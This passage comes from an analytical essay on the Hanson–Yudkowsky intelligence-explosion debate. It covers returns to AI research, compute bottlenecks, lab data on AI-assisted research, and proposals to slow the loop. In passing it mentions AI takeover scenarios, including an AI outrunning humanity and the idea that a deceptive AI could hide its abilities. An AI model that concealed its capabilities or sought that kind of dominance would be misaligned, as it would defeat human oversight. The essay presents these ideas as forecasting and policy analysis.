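Jed Harris, who had worked in process engineering at Intel for two years, disputed Yudkowsky's guess in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He thought that progress probably rises substantially with computing power, almost in proportion to it. The slowest signal paths limit a chip's speed, and engineers find and fix them by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them use smaller safety margins. Harris also recalled a colleague who watched a chip in operation with a scanning electron microscope, using software he had largely written himself, and found the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose.

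Harris estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel would complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky had guessed at a difference of one month in eighteen. Harris's figure covers chip design, not the manufacturing process that determines how many transistors fit on a chip. Improving that process takes a lot of physical experimentation, and he conservatively assumed that more computing power would not speed it up at all. Intel would then get more radical designs, but no sudden rise in the number of transistors. If the process did improve in step with computing power, which he called a very big "if", the whole curve would become steeper.

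Harris's comment, which Hanson cited against Yudkowsky in *What Core Argument?*, also supports Hanson in another way. If Harris was right, Intel's loop was already strong in 2008, yet chips had still improved at a steady exponential rate. Design cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, and simulating them used up the extra computing power. This is what Hanson meant by strong loops with strong brakes. But the engineers in this loop thought at a constant speed. If a year of progress takes one month of computing and eleven months of human work, making the human work instantaneous would speed progress up twelvefold. Harris's estimate, a rough one by his own account, therefore counts heavily against Yudkowsky's guess about Intel but much less against his scenario of researchers who run on chips.

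### Architecture, content and locality

Hanson wrote in *Wrapping Up* that the main disagreement was about locality, or whether one project could get far ahead of the others. He distinguished a mind's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small pieces it accumulates). If AIs follow common standards and improve mainly by gathering content, he argued, the whole industry may grow very quickly, but one project will struggle to get far ahead. To do that, it would need a series of architectural insights, each powerful enough to help it find the next.

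Hanson thought that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would be nowhere near enough, since together they would multiply it only about a millionfold. He measured capability by something like economic output. The world's population is about ten orders of magnitude above one human, and the AI would start far below one human, so he put the growth needed to take over the world at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about 66 doublings. Yudkowsky thought the explosion itself did not have to supply that much. He expected programmers to spend years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which two to six orders of magnitude would take it to nanotechnology, and nanotechnology would supply the rest. Six orders of magnitude is about twenty doublings, so on Yudkowsky's figures Hanson's twenty insights would be enough to reach nanotechnology. Much of their disagreement about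 size therefore depends on what nanotechnology could do.

Hanson asked what evidence there was for such a dense series of insights. In the AI research he had seen, people rearranged a few old architectural ideas and neglected content. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight. His example was Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probable effects, but one example doesn't show that there was a dense series. He wrote that he had exhausted himself trying to work out how much of the problem reduces to large insights, and he gave no estimate.

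Yudkowsky had a better argument that AIs would find it hard to share what they learn. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time, he argued, will each form their own concept of it, and will in effect speak different languages. In 2008 programmers could get data for a new AI, but not ready-made knowledge. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to transfer to a differently built AI, and impossible to transfer to a human brain. Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then converge on standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. He also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and argued that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans already know.

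Large language models don't fit either man's account well. They contain an enormous amount of human knowledge, as Hanson said an AI must, but they acquire it when developers train a general architecture on text. Lenat's Cyc, which Hanson admired and Yudkowsky dismissed, was not a comparable source of that knowledge.

Yudkowsky warned that even shared growth would not protect people. He wrote that it is easier to argue that AIs won't outrun one another than that they won't all outrun humanity. Hanson expected AIs to preserve the property rights and other institutions that kept the peace among them, and thought they would find it hard to exterminate humans without damaging those institutions.

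### Hanson's view since 2008

Hanson later kept the outline of his forecast but lengthened its timescales. In 2008 he spoke of a transition lasting several years, sometime in the next century, after which the economy would double every week to month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later recap in which he expects, if past trends continue, a transition lasting roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster.

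Hanson now judges AI's progress mainly by the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people, and thinks it quite possible that humans will still do some jobs better in 2100. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject extrapolating from how much AI has automated, although they don't expect full automation soon either. AI has automated so little of the economy that extending the trend would put full automation centuries away. They prefer to ask how many core abilities AI still lacks and how quickly it has gained others. Hanson's measure can also miss progress that comes before any jobs disappear. A driverless car has to handle almost every situation on the road before it can replace a driver, so the number of drivers replaced is a poor measure of how close the technology is to working.

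Hanson has also put more weight on culture. He argues that humans had large brains for half a million years, and that their ability to collect and spread innovations set them apart. In his view, the spread of innovations has mattered more for growth than their invention, and small parts of the world rarely outgrow the rest for long. If he is right, Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is much weaker, because the gains Yudkowsky attributes to brain design came largely from culture. But copies of a single AI could pass an improvement to one another almost instantly. If slow spread has held growth back, that limit would disappear first inside one system, and whether the rest of the world kept up would depend on how easily the improvement could spread beyond that system.

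## Later uses of the idea and evidence on the strength of the loop

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked how much thinking ability an AI would gain by using some of what it has to improve itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He proposed that each side in the debate write down a curve for these returns and say which historical observations would refute it.

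Yudkowsky described how the world might look at different values of k. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. People could build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would achieve little because the easy discoveries have already been made. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, since the world economy contributes far more to AI research than any single AI does. He called this "intelligence combustion" and roughly attributed the view to Hanson. If k is far above 1, an AI's own improvements let it overtake everyone else.

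The delay between rounds matters as much as k. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons appeared, and it doubled every two minutes. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that needs new chips for each improvement has to wait for factories to make them, but one that rewrites its own software does not. Most later work is therefore about whether better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could sustain an intelligence explosion.

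Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over Hanson's role as the main defender of gradual change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his long debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Christiano predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Yudkowsky replied that output is a poor measure of AI progress, because regulators can keep useful products off the market and a deceptive AI can hide its abilities. He also expected AI progress itself to be abrupt, as the arrival of the nuclear bomb had been. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. If so, people can measure the loop while it is still weak.

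### Returns to research

Economists describe the loop with two exponents. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

L^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so L is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

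Yudkowsky's researchers who run on their own chips fit this formula with λ = 1 and β = 0. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, which gives his 18, 9 and 4.5 months. A β of zero means that the thirtieth doubling of chip speed takes no more research than the first. But Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Effort grew by about 7% a year and chip density by about 35%. During steady growth, r is the growth rate of density divided by that of effort, so it was about 5. With λ = 1, this gives a β of about 0.2.

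Yudkowsky's assumption was therefore wrong, but correcting it changes his result only slightly. With β at 0.2, the first three doublings take 18, 10 and 6 months, and the explosion comes after 42 months instead of 36. But chips are an unusually favourable case. For the American economy as a whole, the same economists put β at about 3, which makes r about a third. Such an economy can feed its gains back into research indefinitely without exploding, as Hanson had argued.

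The evidence is thinner for AI software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, start from a toy example in which one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers make AI efficient enough for the same hardware to run two AIs. If each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings get shorter by a quarter each time, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

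To estimate the real value, they relied mostly on work by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The table adds Epoch's estimates for other fields, the figure for chips, and a later estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column shows what would happen if AI did all the research, with λ = 1.

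| Field | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 5 | 57% |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 61% |
| Language models | 1.9 | 72% |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | 77% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is an r of about 1 to 4. They reached it partly by allowing for improvements that the measured values miss, such as better use of a model after its main training and abilities that earlier models lacked. They thought each might double r. These allowances are guesses, and much of the argument depends on them because several of the measured values are close to 1.

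Progress could be fast even if r were below 1. If software capacity initially doubled in a month and r were 0.7, it would grow about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to recent AI progress from all causes. Davidson and Houlden therefore modelled the starting speed as well in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and they used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In their model, r falls as software approaches its physical limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress within a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the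 exact numbers.

### Chips for experiments

Laboratories also acquired far more computing power over the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the additional experiments they could run. If so, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for scarce chips, and if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research however much labour is added. In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software explosion unless improvements get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could cause an explosion unaided.

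They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in this period, and they looked at how far the laboratories shifted from people to chips. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible. Then they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, which grow more expensive as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more of these large experiments.

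The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took this ratio from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

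The answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, much of that reduction is lost.

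*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) separates two requirements that are usually combined in r. AI has to take over more of the tasks in AI research, because otherwise the tasks left to people limit progress. It also has to do each task with less computing power, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, because AI's efficiency has grown only slightly faster than laboratories' staff (about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulated cases, which Tadepalli declines to treat as a probability. The model omits computing power for experiments, so it leaves Whitfill and Wu's question open.

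Efficiency is also the hardest part to measure. One of Tadepalli's sources implies that AI becomes 3.2 times as efficient every year, while another implies an annual improvement of only 9%. The first figure alone would put the efficiency return at 1.4, and the second would put it at 0.1. The low figure excludes improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of the model, which account for most of the progress between 2012 and 2023. If those improvements require ever larger training runs, a loop running on a fixed set of chips will gain much less from them than the historical trend suggests.

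### What a laboratory would lose without its models

Yudkowsky tested the strength of Intel's loop by asking how much its engineers would slow down on old computers. One can test AI laboratories the same way, by asking how much slower their research would be without their current models.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detailed answer from inside a laboratory. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it had asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its newest model, Mythos Preview, than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure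 was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. In a trial in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Yet participants in a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial. METR (2026) later estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for some of the programmers from the trial and by 4% for new recruits, with margins of error that include no effect. The true gain may be larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

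More code doesn't translate directly into faster research either. At Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck because people struggle to check code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its AI agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures like these.

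Estimates differ on how far overall AI progress lags behind gains in researchers' speed. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress through AI assistance would take about ten times the productivity uplift it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. If half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, overall progress doubles when software progress triples. If that takes researchers who are five times as fast, software progress rises as the 0.68th power of their speed. If it takes researchers who are forty times as fast (ten times the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey), the exponent is only 0.30. For a given β, r is proportional to this exponent, so Redwood's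 guess implies an r more than twice as high as Anthropic's estimate does.

METR, an outside organization, estimated the overall effect after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one instead of twice, so research would be about 40% slower. Yudkowsky had guessed that computers a hundred times slower would slow Intel's progress by about 6%.

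By his test, the loop at Anthropic is already much stronger than the one he imagined at Intel. This doesn't show that r is above 1, because a laboratory can double its pace with AI and then find that each further improvement in its models speeds up research less than the one before. Faster progress alone doesn't show what caused it, either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, but attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers could have produced that speed-up without help from AI.

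### The forecasts of 2008

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode, and thought it would be some evidence against his view if programmers pushed an AI smoothly to human level. Programmers have since pushed AI well past people on some parts of AI research, and progress has neither stalled nor exploded. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

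Yudkowsky's forecast, however, was about an AI that redesigns itself, whereas people still choose most of the goals. Anthropic also tested whether its models could pick a better next step than its researchers had. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. When the researcher had chosen well, judges preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This partial, uneven help resembles the mediocre stage that Christiano predicted more than either of Yudkowsky's outcomes. The models also do more than Engelbart's tools did, because they do some of the thinking.

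Yudkowsky underestimated deep learning, the method behind these models. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4 was smarter than he had thought the technology would become. He had expected deep insights into the design of minds to matter most. Anthropic writes that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is closer to Hanson's picture of many small improvements. But Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be uploads, and machine learning has advanced much faster than the technology for copying brains.

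The central forecast is still open because no AI yet builds its successor without people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Slowing the loop

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI have mostly considered rules about chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Eth and Davidson warn that such rules could quickly become outdated if software improves rapidly on existing hardware. Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency gains instead. In Tadepalli's model, an efficiency return about 6% below the central estimate would prevent an explosion, however many tasks AI took over. But a regulator would have to know the true rate of improvement, which researchers measure less accurately than any other quantity.

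Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development, and expects it would slow down too if other leading developers verifiably did so. A milder measure would be a law requiring laboratories to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Somewhat like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, the wait would set a minimum time for each round, so doubling times could not shrink toward zero. A laboratory could complete at most four such rounds a year, even if its AI did research almost instantly.

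The rule's effect would depend largely on which models it covered and what laboratories did during the wait. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models, called Astra, to more secure systems. The computing power allocated to them in one type of training fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Under a waiting rule, researchers could keep working with the previous model until the 90 days were over. A laboratory might also avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly stronger models, unless the law measured the total gain since the last wait.
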